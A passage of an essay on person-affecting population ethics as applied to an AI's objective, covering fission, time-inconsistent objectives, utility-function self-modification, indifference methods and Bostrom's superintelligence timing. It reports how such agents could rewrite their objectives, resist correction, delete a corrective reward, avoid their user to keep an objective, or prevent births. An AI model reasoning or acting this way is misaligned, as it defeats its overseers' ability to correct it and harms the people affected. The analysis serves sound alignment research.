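The best reply is that splitting benefits the person who splits. In a comment on Thornley's paper, Michael St Jules argues that Repugnant Fission is worse for nobody. He compares it to trading a wonderful life of modest length for an extremely long one that is barely worth living at each moment. If that seems a bad trade, the problem is how we add up welfare within a life. He adds that he sympathises with person-affecting views mainly because he objects to making existing people worse off to add even one person, rather than because of the repugnant conclusion.

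Thornley replies that we also have to consider the successors, each of whom has a mediocre life and is fully connected to someone who could have had a wonderful one. In the ordinary repugnant conclusion, most of the people with mediocre lives would otherwise never have existed.

St Jules seems right about cases where everyone splits and benefits from it. But an agent might take resources from nine people to make copies of a tenth. The nine lose welfare and have no special connection to the copies, so they have the same complaint as the existing people in costly creation. Thornley's argument is strongest in this case, which is also the one a designer has most reason to worry about.

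### Limits on what successors add

A designer could try to keep the benefit of survival without rewarding large numbers of copies. St Jules suggests counting only the successor with the highest welfare, provided none of them has a bad life. Under this rule, Nora scores 30 if she splits, so the agent leaves her alone. Anna scores 100 under Split B and 70 under Split C, so the agent chooses Split B. Righty then has 10, when both successors could have had 60.

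The incentives get worse after a split. If the cap still applies once Nora's 100 successors are living separate lives, the agent can kill 99 of them to raise the last one from 30 to 31. For successors with bad lives, St Jules considers counting all of them or only the worst-off. Suppose the hundred miserable workers are copies of an existing person. If only the worst-off counts, the agent creates them, because the penalty is 5 and existing people gain 10. It doesn't create them if they all count, because the penalty is then 500.

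His other suggestion is to give full weight to the best-off successor, a weight of r to the next, r² to the one after, and so on, with r between 0 and 1. However many successors there are, their total can't exceed

w / (1 − r),

where w is the welfare of the best-off. With r at one half, Nora's successors are worth almost 60 points, so the agent still splits her, and three successors are already enough (52.5 against 50). With r at 0.4 or below, it leaves her alone.

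But the limit applies to each person separately. Suppose r is one half and every original and every copy has a welfare of 50. Copying one person a hundred times adds less than 50 points, while copying a hundred people once each adds 2,500. The agent will therefore spread the copying across the population.

#### Averaging

Another rule treats splitting as an even lottery over which successor you become, so that only their average welfare counts. Nora scores 30, and the number of copies makes no difference. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue against averaging as an account of what is good for the person who splits. They compare three results of the brain transplants, in which every year of life is equally good:

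- Lefty lives 40 years and the other transplant fails.
- Lefty lives 40 years and Righty lives 20.
- Both live 40 years.

The second is at least as good for you as the first, because it adds a relation to Righty that would be worth having by itself. The third is better than the second, because Righty lives longer. The third must therefore be better than the first, but averaging counts them as equally good.

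This assumes that Righty's existence doesn't affect the value of your relation to Lefty, which a defender of averaging will deny. Averaging's implications for suffering are harder to defend. In a case from Thornley, Lefty will have a welfare of −100 unless the agent also creates Righty, which puts Lefty at −180 and Righty at −10. Creating Righty raises the average to −95, so an agent that averages will make Lefty much worse off and create a second miserable person.

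Averaging also gives each of Nora's hundred successors a hundredth of an ordinary person's weight, so the agent would let one of them lose 30 points to give somebody else one point. *The Just Soul* (2014) offers a reason to reject this, arguing that selves with competing claims on each other are separate units of moral concern even if they are physically and psychologically continuous. Two people who gradually became the day self and the night self of one person would still count separately. Nora's successors, who have separate bodies and could easily want the same resources, seem to have an even stronger case for being counted separately.

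### Deciding who the successors are

Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by changing the account of identity. On one proposal, all the successors are the same person as the original. Thornley objects that harming Lefty to benefit Righty would then be like harming Anna on Monday to benefit her on Tuesday. The proposal also doesn't remove the incentive to copy. If the agent adds up everything that happens to this one person across all her bodies, splitting Nora still scores 3,000.

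On David Lewis's multiple-occupancy view, Lefty and Righty both existed before the split and shared one body. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) defends this view against Jacob Ross's claim that fission can't be reconciled with everyday moral thinking.

In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) show what happens when a utilitarian holds that a person who will later split is already several people sharing one body. Six people share a pie, and a sixth of it gives each of them 32 units of enjoyment. One of them will split into a hundred people next week. If a hundred people already occupy that body, giving it the whole pie adds 31 units for each of them, or 3,100 in total, while the other five together lose only 160. An AI that reasoned this way would favour anyone certain to be copied later, even when distributing things they would finish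 enjoying before the copying.

A simpler reply is to treat copies as new people. Thornley's paper on critical levels describes "fire accounts", on which a life is like a fire, and anything lit after it goes out is a different fire. If Nora keeps running on her own machine while the agent makes copies elsewhere, she counts and the copies are contingent people. This covers ordinary digital copying but doesn't settle the brain case, where both halves are continuous with the original.

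The drawback of a fire account is that it treats any interruption as a death. Thornley imagines people whose brains and bodies repeatedly blink out of existence and back, and whose lives are otherwise wonderful. Each blink would end one life and start another. An agent with a narrow objective would therefore have no reason to restart a paused digital mind, or to restore one from a backup, if doing so left an existing person even one point worse off. Moving a mind to a new machine and deleting the old copy would count as killing.

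For a designer, these mistakes are probably less dangerous than giving the AI a reason to copy people without limit, and separate rules about backups could prevent some of them. But accepting the reply means giving up Parfit's claim that splitting can be as good as survival.

Splitting also causes problems for objectives with a neutral level. Suppose the level is 4 and people repeatedly split in two, with each successor living a stretch worth 1 before splitting again. If the agent subtracts the neutral level for even one successor in each pair, every split adds 2 points and subtracts at least 4. Thornley points out that enough of these good lives would score worse than any population of awful ones. If the agent subtracts nothing for successors, it again has a reason to split people into huge numbers of barely worthwhile lives.

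### Counting moments instead of people

To apply any of the rules so far, a designer has to know which later person, if any, is the same person as each earlier one. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument that we can only stipulate answers to such questions, not discover them, and that a stipulation can't determine what anyone ought to do. A designer could avoid the question by counting moments of people's lives instead of people.

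Briggs and Nolan consider adding up the welfare of every such moment. This solves the pie problem, because only six people-at-a-time are eating. But a life that improves from a wretched childhood to a happy old age seems better than the same life in reverse, and the sum ranks them equally because their moments are equally good. A more serious problem for a person-affecting objective is that the sum includes everyone's moments. If welfare adds up over time, this is the total view again, and splitting Nora scores 3,000.

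The alternative is to apply the restriction itself to moments, so that a moment counts only if it exists in every outcome. This removes any reason to keep Alice alive for the sake of her future welfare. It also removes any reason to make her next hour pleasant instead of painful, because the pleasant and painful moments are different moments.

Adding a penalty for bad moments, as V₁ does for bad lives, makes this worse. Suppose Alice has a disease that the agent can cure, and her remaining life would contain 45 points of good moments and 10 points of bad ones. Curing her scores −10 and letting her die scores 0, so the agent lets her die. It would also kill a healthy person painlessly to prevent a future headache. If good moments can offset the bad ones, curing Alice scores 0, which only ties with letting her die. A neutral level has a similar effect. Thornley notes that if each new moment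 carried a penalty of 4, dying now would be better for you than living through a next moment worth less than 4.

The designer could match Alice's moments in one outcome with her moments in another, so that a pleasant noon counts as better than a painful one. This already relies on personal identity over time, and it still gives no value to unmatched moments. Ten more hours at 5 points each would then count as worse than a single hour at 6 followed by death.

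What people want at the present moment could still matter. If Alice now wants to be alive tomorrow, keeping her alive satisfies a desire that exists whatever the agent does. But her enjoyment tomorrow would have no value in itself, and a present desire that she suffer tomorrow would count just as much. The agent would also have no reason to preserve a being that had no desires about its future, however good that future would be.

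A less extreme version gives later moments more weight the more closely they are connected to someone who counts now, much as McMahan does when measuring the harm of death. This restores a reason to keep Alice alive, but it also restores the reason to copy Nora, because each of her successors is at first as closely connected to her as her own next moment would have been. If the average weight over their lives were one half, splitting her would still score 1,500, while not splitting her could score at most 50.

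## Letting the set of counted people change over time

An agent that counts everyone alive at the time of each choice will count different people next year, because some people will have died and others will have been born. Its objective therefore changes with each birth and death, even if its code stays the same. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (January 2010) examines the consequences by comparing three objectives for a superintelligent AI. Each adds up how well a world-history, w, satisfies people's preferences, but each counts a different set of people.

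| Objective | Whose preferences count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| U | Everyone who exists at some time in w | The AI can choose who those people are |
| U′ | Everyone alive at the time of the decision | The objective changes with births and deaths |
| U″ | Everyone alive at a fixed date, T₀ | Nobody born later ever counts |

U′ removes U's incentive to kill people and replace them with others who are easier to satisfy, because the victims count when the AI makes that decision and their replacements don't.

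An AI with the objective U′ will later revise any plan it makes today. Today's plan is the best one for people alive today, but tomorrow the AI will change it to suit whoever is alive then. By today's standard that change is a loss, so an AI that can modify itself should prevent it by replacing U′ with U″ and setting T₀ to the moment of the rewrite.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes the same behaviour in an AI that changes how it weights future rewards as they get closer. Such an AI would in some sense regard its future selves as other agents. It can't prefer its future preferences to its present ones, because the future ones would then already be its present preferences. If it can easily edit its utility function, it can make its later self do what its earlier self would have wanted.

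Deaths cause the problem too. If someone wants a burial, U′ gives the AI a reason to promise her one while she is alive, but no reason to keep the promise after she dies unless a living person cares about it. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a similar objective with a large penalty for deaths. The AI would judge each decision by people's current preferences and ignore how the decision would change them. For example, it would decide whether to industrialise a tribe by what the tribe wants now, and afterwards follow what the industrialised tribe wants. Another commenter asked what would stop the AI from immediately rewriting itself to follow present preferences for ever. A third pointed out that the AI could save someone's life by freezing her and then disregard her, since a frozen person has no current preferences. Armstrong conceded that the idea didn't work as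 he had hoped.

### Alice and Bob

*Total Utility is Illusionary*, an online post, proposes "delta utilitarianism", under which a government judges each action by how it affects the people who are its constituents at that moment. People who don't exist yet are not constituents, so this is a form of presentism. A commenter tested the proposal on an example with two people. Alice is alive now, and Bob will be born whatever the agent does. The agent chooses between u and v before Bob's birth, and between x and y after it.

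In the first example, u and x each give Alice 1 and Bob nothing, while v and y each give Bob 2 and Alice nothing. In the second, the agent's actions have these effects:

- u gives Alice 1 and Bob −1
- v gives Alice 0 and Bob 2
- x gives Alice 2 and Bob −2
- y gives Alice 0 and Bob 1.

The table adds up the results of each plan.

| Plan | First example: Alice | Bob | Total | Second example: Alice | Bob | Total |
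|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u then x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| u then y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v then x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| v then y | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the first example, an agent that can't commit in advance picks u, because only Alice counts. Once Bob is born, it counts both and picks y. If it could commit at the start, it would choose u then x, which gives Alice one more point and Bob two fewer. Committing makes the agent consistent, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

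The uncommitted agent also picks u then y in the second example, but here v then x would be better by both of its standards. Alice would have 2 instead of 1, the total would be 2 instead of 1, and Bob would have 0 either way. The commenter called this a prisoner's dilemma with your future self, and the payoffs match one exactly. If the earlier self cares about Alice's score and the later self about the total, each does better by its own standard by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. But both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

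Foresight alone doesn't help, because the agent can predict that it will choose y after Bob's birth whatever it did before, so u still looks better than v. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use game theory to prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows it discounts the future inconsistently. If we similarly treat Alice and Bob's case as a game between the agent's two selves and work backwards from the last choice, the answer is again u then y.

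Another commenter had imagined a robot that identifies who is alive before each choice and does whatever benefits those people most. The commenter claimed that this robot would refuse if asked to commit to v then x, since it has no reason to care about Bob. The first commenter replied that the commitment would give Alice an extra point, and the other admitted the mistake. But a robot free to make any commitment would choose u then x instead, which gives Alice 3 and leaves Bob at −3.

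Foresight helps when the first choice affects what the agent will want to do next. A critic of delta utilitarianism asked how much parents should pay for a technology that protects their future baby from conditions such as spina bifida. Suppose protection would reduce the parents' welfare by 5 points, the condition would reduce the child's by 30, and a complete cure after birth would reduce the parents' by 20.

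A presentist agent that doesn't look ahead refuses the protection, then chooses the cure as soon as the child counts. An agent that looks ahead accepts the 5-point loss from the protection so that the parents don't lose 15 points later. But an agent that can bind its later choices refuses both the protection and the cure, and the child loses 30 points.

### A reason to prevent births

If newcomers will count once they exist, the agent will later take resources from existing people to help them. That is a loss under the agent's current objective, so the agent has a reason to prevent the newcomers from being born. Suppose ten people exist and ten more will be born unless the agent intervenes. The newcomers could support themselves at a welfare of 10 each without making the existing people worse off, but the agent could raise each newcomer to 30 by taking 10 points from each existing person.

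| Plan | Existing people | Newcomers | Score today | Score after the births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the births and share | 10 at 40 | 10 at 30 | 400 | 700 |
| Allow the births and ignore the newcomers | 10 at 50 | 10 at 10 | 500 | 600 |
| Use up the resources before the births | 10 at 45 | 10 at 5 | 450 | 500 |
| Prevent the births | 10 at 50 | – | 500 | 500 |

After the births, the agent will share, because 700 is more than 600. It can predict this today, so unless it does something to change what happens later, existing people will end up with 400. Let N be the total welfare of existing people if nobody else is born, and S their total if newcomers arrive and the agent shares with them. The agent will prevent the births whenever the cost to existing people is less than

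N − S,

which is 100 points here. It would pay the same price to bind its later self to ignore the newcomers. If it can do neither, it will use up the resources early, even though this wastes 50 points that existing people could have had.

Newcomers can be a burden under any objective, for instance because they need food. The incentive here is different because these newcomers burden others only if the agent starts counting them.

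Necessitarianism has the same problem in this case. The newcomers are contingent people while the agent can still prevent their births, and they become necessary afterwards. A necessitarian agent that could not prevent the births would count the newcomers from the start and plan to share. It would also choose v then y in both examples with Alice and Bob, because Bob exists in every plan.

Parents can face a similar conflict with their later selves. *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a review of Dasgupta's book on population ethics, describes a theory on which people give less weight to the children they could have than to themselves and the children they already have, but know that they will want to share equally with any child once it is born. Suppose a woman would have a welfare of 50 without a child, while she and a child would have 30 each. If she gives the child's welfare half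 weight beforehand, having the child scores 45, so she stays childless. At full weight, it would score 60. The theory favours a smaller population with more consumption per person than the total view does.

An agent's expectation that it will count newcomers later can also protect them. In the miserable workers test, a presentist agent creates a hundred workers at −5 because this raises each of the ten existing people from 50 to 51. Suppose the agent could release the workers once they existed, which would leave them at 5 over their whole lives and each existing person at 48. It would count the workers by then and release them, because the total would be 980 instead of 10. An agent that foresees this doesn't create the workers, since the existing people's total would fall from 500 to 480. If the agent can bind itself never to count the workers, it creates them and keeps them at work.

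### Whether the agent has to rewrite itself

In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Mitchell Porter objected that an AI would have to be badly programmed to replace U′ with U″. U′ depends on time, whereas U″ takes the value of U′ at one moment and uses it forever, so they score the same future differently. Porter thought the phrase "current utility function" was ambiguous when the function depends on time.

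The phrase can mean the standard that applies today, which judges the whole future by the interests of people alive today. An agent that uses this standard will want to keep it, as Wei Dai argued. But it can also mean one permanent rule that counts people in each period while they are alive:

W(w) = Σₜ Σᵢ uᵢₜ(w), summed over every period t and every person i alive in it,

where uᵢₜ is how well person i fares in period t. An agent that maximises W has no reason to rewrite itself, because it already expects to count newcomers when they arrive, and ignoring them would lower its score.

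Porter is right that the rewrite depends on the reading, but the reading that avoids it also removes the person-affecting restriction. If W adds up welfare over time, it is the total view, so the agent again has a reason to create people and replace existing ones. If W adds up satisfied preferences, the agent can fill later periods with easily satisfied people, as it could under U.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove results about agents that can edit their own utility functions, and these line up with the two readings. They compare three designs:

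- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to give itself a function that assigns the highest score to everything.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function and assumes it will keep acting on it. It doesn't care whether it modifies itself, so it may do so by accident and behave badly afterwards.
- A "realistic" agent also scores the future with its present function, but it predicts how a change would affect its behaviour. It makes only harmless changes.

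Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, but the realistic agent refuses because its later self would no longer try to win at chess.

An agent that maximises W resembles the hedonistic agent, except that it changes its future standard by deciding who is born. A presentist agent that looks ahead resembles the realistic agent and shares its main drawback. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist corrections to a badly chosen objective. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Adding people to the counted set as they are born also changes the utility function in this way.

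*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal model in which the reward depends on a parameter, θ, that can change at each step. The next θ depends on the state of the world, the current θ and the AI's action. The model is meant for human preferences, and the paper argues that existing alignment methods may reward AIs for influencing those preferences in questionable ways. A designer could use the same model with θ as the list of people alive, so that causing or preventing a birth would influence θ.

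### Freezing the set

A designer could give the agent U″ from the start, rather than leave the agent to adopt it. A frozen objective is consistent, and it gives the agent no reason to prevent births to protect its later plans. But the agent still chooses u then x in both of the Alice and Bob examples, and it never shares with the ten newcomers. Wei Dai asked whether the preferences of those alive at some arbitrary time should shape the whole future of the universe, and thought most utilitarians would say no. If the agent freezes its own objective, T₀ may just be when it first works out how to edit its code.

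Several commenters were happy with a frozen objective. One of them, wedrifid, pointed out that many people alive now care about future people, so an AI serving present preferences would take future people into account anyway. Kutta argued that present people already care about everything worth considering, including future humans and animals, and that adding anything else would be arbitrary.

This can work for an objective that counts preferences about the future. In the depletion test, each existing person gains one point and the successors lose 300 in total. An existing person would prefer to conserve even if she cared only slightly about the successors, as long as she valued a point of their welfare more than one three-hundredth as much as a point of her own.

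It works much less well if the objective counts lifetime welfare. Existing people's concern for their successors then matters only through its effect on their own lives, and their scores of 50 and 51 already include any such effect. So the agent still uses up the resources. Once everyone in the frozen set has died, the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another.

Even with preferences, later people get only as much protection as earlier people choose to give them. The agent gives no independent weight to what a child born the day after T₀ wants, even if the earlier generation misjudges what she needs. LauraABJ, another commenter, worried that fixing the objective to the people living today would leave no room for growth and change, but she didn't think following changing preferences was safe either. She argued that a heroin addict prefers heroin while addicted, and that repeatedly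 serving altered preferences could end with everyone choosing artificial pleasure.

### Counting later people from the start

The designer could avoid updating the set by including later people from the start. If the set includes everyone who will ever exist, the objective is U again. Wei Dai wondered whether it might help to also include possible people, as the economist Robin Hanson does in his approach. But giving equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences achieves nothing, because each set has an exact opposite that cancels it out.

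Hanson replied that the preferences of existing creatures would break the tie. The agent would create the creatures that existing ones want, then satisfy the new creatures' preferences too. This gives existing creatures a good deal of control over which new ones are created.

Hanson calls his view "dealism" and thinks of morality as a deal that can include more or fewer creatures. He warned that leaving out possible creatures may be a slippery slope, with the designers next dropping future creatures and then animals, until only they and their friends remain. But he also said that creatures get weight in a deal because they have something to offer, or because someone with something to offer cares about them. People who haven't been born have nothing to offer, so by that reasoning they depend on the goodwill of the living, as they do under a frozen objective.

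A less sweeping option is to count the people who would exist if the agent followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a method that a designer could adapt for this. They imagine a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves alcohol to anyone wearing one. If the robot earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This has an expected reward of 0.99, compared with about 0.50 for following the age rule.

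Their solution makes the reward for serving a drink depend on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot can't change that, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Similarly, an agent can't change who would have existed under a default policy.

If the ten newcomers would be born by default, they now count from the start. Preventing their births scores 500 and sharing scores 700, so the incentive to prevent births disappears. But the agent would again make existing people worse off to create new ones, though only those on a fixed list. It would accept a further loss of almost 200 points to existing people to make sure those ten are born.

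Large actions also change who is born, so soon after the agent departed from its default, most people being born would be missing from the list, and their welfare would never count. The designer could match them with people on the list, as wide views do, but the objective would then protect places in the next generation rather than particular people.

### Making the agent indifferent to the change

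Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a way to let an objective change without giving the agent a reason to interfere. When the change happens, the agent receives a corrective reward,

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h),

where R is the old objective, R′ is the new one and h is everything that has happened so far. V* is the best total the agent could have expected under the old objective, and V is the total it actually expects under the new one. C makes up for whatever the agent loses through the change and takes away whatever it gains. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R until the change and optimally for R′ afterwards.

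In the first example with Alice and Bob, the old objective counts only Alice and the new one counts both. After choosing u, the agent could have reached 2 under the old objective, but it will choose y and reach 3 under the new one. The corrective reward is therefore 2 − 3 = −1, which leaves the agent with a total of 2. It would have got the same total by committing itself to x, so it gains nothing by rewriting its objective.

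This protects Bob, who gets 2 instead of nothing. In the second example, the agent still chooses u then y, even though v then x is better by both standards. The compensation makes the agent behave as if it didn't know the change was coming, so it can't plan for it.

That is a bigger problem for births. In the case of the ten newcomers, the agent scores both causing and preventing the births at 500, because it evaluates the births as if it would go on ignoring the newcomers. It no longer has a reason to prevent the births, but any small side benefit is now a reason to cause them. If creating the newcomers gives existing people one extra point in total, the agent creates them for a score of 501, then shares with them, which leaves existing people with 401. It also creates the miserable workers for a score of 510, then releases them, which leaves existing people with 480.

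The correction isn't stable either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it has no reason to protect C. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which should make the correction more stable and probably wouldn't alter the agent's behaviour.

A designer could get similar behaviour without a corrective reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes agents that take their own inconsistency into account from agents that ignore it. In one example, an agent rewarded for gathering rocks anticipates that its objective may change, so it avoids its user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores its inconsistency plans as if its present objective would last, so it has no motive to avoid its user.

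The proposal for delta utilitarianism openly accepts the inconsistency. It argues that any group's preferences will change as people join, leave and change their minds, so a way of making decisions has to cope with that. This seems right about governments, but a government that borrows heavily because the next generation can't vote is also following its constituents' preferences, and few people would say it handles changes in its population well.

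### Agreements between earlier and later selves

A designer could have the agent's earlier and later selves agree on a plan instead of hiding the change from the agent. In the second example they should agree on v then x, which is better for both than u then y. But once the earlier self has chosen v, the later self does better by its own standard if it chooses y instead of x, and the earlier self can no longer respond. The agreement holds only if the designer builds in a way to enforce it.

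In the first example, Alice's score and the total add up to 4 under every plan, so any gain for one self is an equal loss for the other, and they have nothing to negotiate. Bargaining also depends on which selves exist. A self that counts Bob exists only if Bob is born, so if the agent controls births, its earlier self can get its way by preventing them.

Choosing a single policy in advance solves the enforcement problem, but the designer still has to decide how to score policies. If only people alive at the start count, the best policy for Alice is u then x in both examples, as with a frozen objective. If everyone who will exist counts, the best policy is v then y.

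A compromise is to first work out what the agent would do without any commitment. The agent then considers only policies that leave no newcomer worse off than under that baseline, and chooses the one that is best for existing people. In the second example, this selects v then x. In the first, it permits u then y or v then x, which give Alice and Bob the same totals. The agent would also pay for the baby's protection before birth instead of the more expensive cure.

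This rule forbids the agent to ignore the ten newcomers after they are born or to use up the resources beforehand, because either would leave them with less than the 30 they would otherwise get. But it still allows the agent to prevent their births, since nobody would then exist to be worse off. The agent would choose to do this because existing people would have 500 instead of 400.

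## Applying the restriction to future generations

The tests so far specify who exists in each option and how well each life goes. Most real decisions are harder to specify this way, because a large policy changes who will be born and nobody can predict its results with certainty.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, explains that any policy that greatly affects future people also alters the circumstances in which present people conceive, so different children are born, who then affect other people's lives. Within several centuries, almost no one alive would have existed under the alternative policy. The number of people changes too, since different people choose to have different numbers of children.

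A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a child has the same identity under both policies only if both parents do and the policy leaves the conception undisturbed, which happens with probability q. If people pair up at random, the share of the nth generation who exist under both policies is

sₙ = q^(2ⁿ − 1).

If the policy disturbs one conception in ten, the share of people who would have existed anyway is 90 per cent in the first generation, 48 per cent in the third and 0.1 per cent in the sixth. If it disturbs only one in a hundred, the share still falls below 1 per cent by the ninth.

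A narrow objective therefore gives almost no weight to anyone beyond the next few generations, and little to most people not yet conceived. Suppose the depletion test continued for 1,000 generations, with ten different people in each living at 20 instead of 50. The total loss would be 300,000 points, but the agent would still use up the resources to gain ten points for existing people. The reasoning is that favouring the present is better for some people and worse for nobody. According to Wilkinson, the philosophers Kieran Setiya and Michael Plant both appeal to this reasoning.

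The difference is even larger for extinction. Thomas imagines a Good Future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives and an Extinct Future with none. On the total view, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with the same chance of the Good Future is worth more than ten times the wellbeing of everyone now alive. On a narrow view, this change has value only if extinction would also harm people who count. If a catastrophe would kill people who each have 40 years left, a one-in-a-thousand risk of it shortens each person's expected life by about two weeks. An agent that counted only existing people would accept that risk for any benefit worth more to each of them than two weeks of life.

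### Superintelligence and the life expectancy of existing people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this way of counting to the question of when to launch AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007).

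The simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, people can expect 140 years if the launch goes ahead and 40 if it doesn't. More generally, the launch increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when

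x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years and didn't improve the quality of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 per cent, the 40 years are worth about 18 discounted years and the 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the acceptable risk in the same all-or-nothing choice to 44 per cent.

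Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk before launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which it is falling. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current level each year, the agent should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32 per cent. Existing people can then expect 774 years of life, compared with 700 if the agent launches immediately.

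Waiting 50 years would cut the extinction risk to under 4 per cent, but existing people's life expectancy would fall to 414 years because most of them would die before the launch. The agent therefore accepts an extra 28 percentage points of risk for the sake of people alive today. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work reached a very different result because it also counted future generations, which can make even very long delays worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

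In this model, the acceptable risk stays at 32 per cent while the actual risk keeps falling, so the remaining wait gets shorter. This answers a commenter on the paper who worried that an agent using the model would postpone the launch for ever, because each year's population would have the same reason to wait. But Bostrom describes how delay could still continue indefinitely if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, since each new group may postpone the launch again.

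Bostrom's more detailed models add safety tests, variable rates of safety progress, and diminishing returns to extra years of life. In these models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, sets aside digital minds, and says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

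### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The same commenter used this to construct an equivalent deal, in which an AI would kill 97 per cent of people now and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the simple model favours the deal, although most people would find it horrifying.

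The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble worse than this deal, since humanity ends if the gamble fails, while the deal leaves survivors who can have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if both had the same measured results. Some egalitarians would object to the deal because it gives people such unequal lives, even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of survival.

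These are reasonable distinctions for a human decision maker, but the sum of existing people's life-years includes none of them, so an AI that maximised that sum would take the deal. To prevent this, the designer would need a separate rule against killing, or a formula that gives extra weight to the worst off.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects more strongly to the choice of whom to count. He considers Bostrom's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour a fast launch and then deny that they are recommendations. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially when a catastrophe could happen before the promised second analysis.

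Häggström also argues that the models leave out much of what existing people want. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and friends, but suggests that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. This covers only concern among people now alive. Häggström cares about future generations too, and he thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence.

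The complaint about deniability is harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and discusses it early on. The point about preferences is stronger, because if existing people want humanity to continue, an objective that counts only the length and quality of their lives misses something they value. A frozen objective based on lifetime welfare had the same problem.

### When a person's existence is uncertain

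Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. When a choice affects the probability that someone will exist, the designer also has to decide how to compare that person's prospects across the options. Thomas shows why two obvious methods fail.

The first method treats non-existence as a welfare of zero and compares expected welfare. Suppose one option gives Adam and Eve 10 each, while another gives Adam 15 and Eve a tiny chance of existing, also at 15. Eve's expected welfare in the second option is almost zero, so she appears to lose nearly ten points, which outweighs Adam's gain of five. The method therefore requires the agent to create Eve for certain. Applied generally, it leads back to the total view.

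An exception for people who are certain not to exist doesn't help, because the agent would be allowed to leave Adam at 10 and never create Eve, but not to raise Adam to 15 and give Eve a tiny chance of a good life.

The second method compares how well a person can expect to fare if she exists. Suppose one act is certain to create Eve with a welfare of −10, and another has a tiny chance of creating her with a welfare of −11. The method favours the first act because −10 is better than −11, even though that act guarantees a miserable life and the second would almost certainly avoid one.

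#### Thomas's three principles

Thomas's solution is to reduce risky choices to choices without risk. He proposes three principles for deciding when two choices between a pair of options should get the same verdict:

- For each person, what matters is the probability of each combination of results, meaning how she would fare under one option and how she would fare under the other.
- In each possible state of the world, what matters is how many people have each combination of results, regardless of who they are.
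- Multiplying the number of people with each pattern of interests by the same factor makes no difference.

Thomas proves that if a theory satisfies all three, its verdicts in cases without risk determine its verdicts in risky cases. A theory that maximises total welfare has to maximise expected total welfare. A theory that maximises average welfare has to maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which isn't the same as the expected average. If there is an equal chance of either one person with welfare 100 or 99 people with welfare 10 each, the expected average is 55, but Thomas's ratio is 10.9.

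These principles also support the commenter's comparison. The first principle makes a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together equivalent to a lottery in which 3 per cent survive. The second makes that lottery equivalent to a plan that names the survivors in advance. So if only existing people's interests are at stake, anyone who accepts both principles must treat Bostrom's gamble and the deal alike. Someone who thinks the deal is worse has to reject one of the principles or appeal to something beyond welfare.

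#### What the wide, hard view implies for extinction

In a 2019 talk, Thomas applied the principles to what he considered probably the most popular type of view. It is wide and also hard, meaning that creating good lives can't justify making existing people worse off. Let A be the option with the larger expected number of contingent people. The agent chooses A over B if the following sum is positive, and B over A if it is negative:

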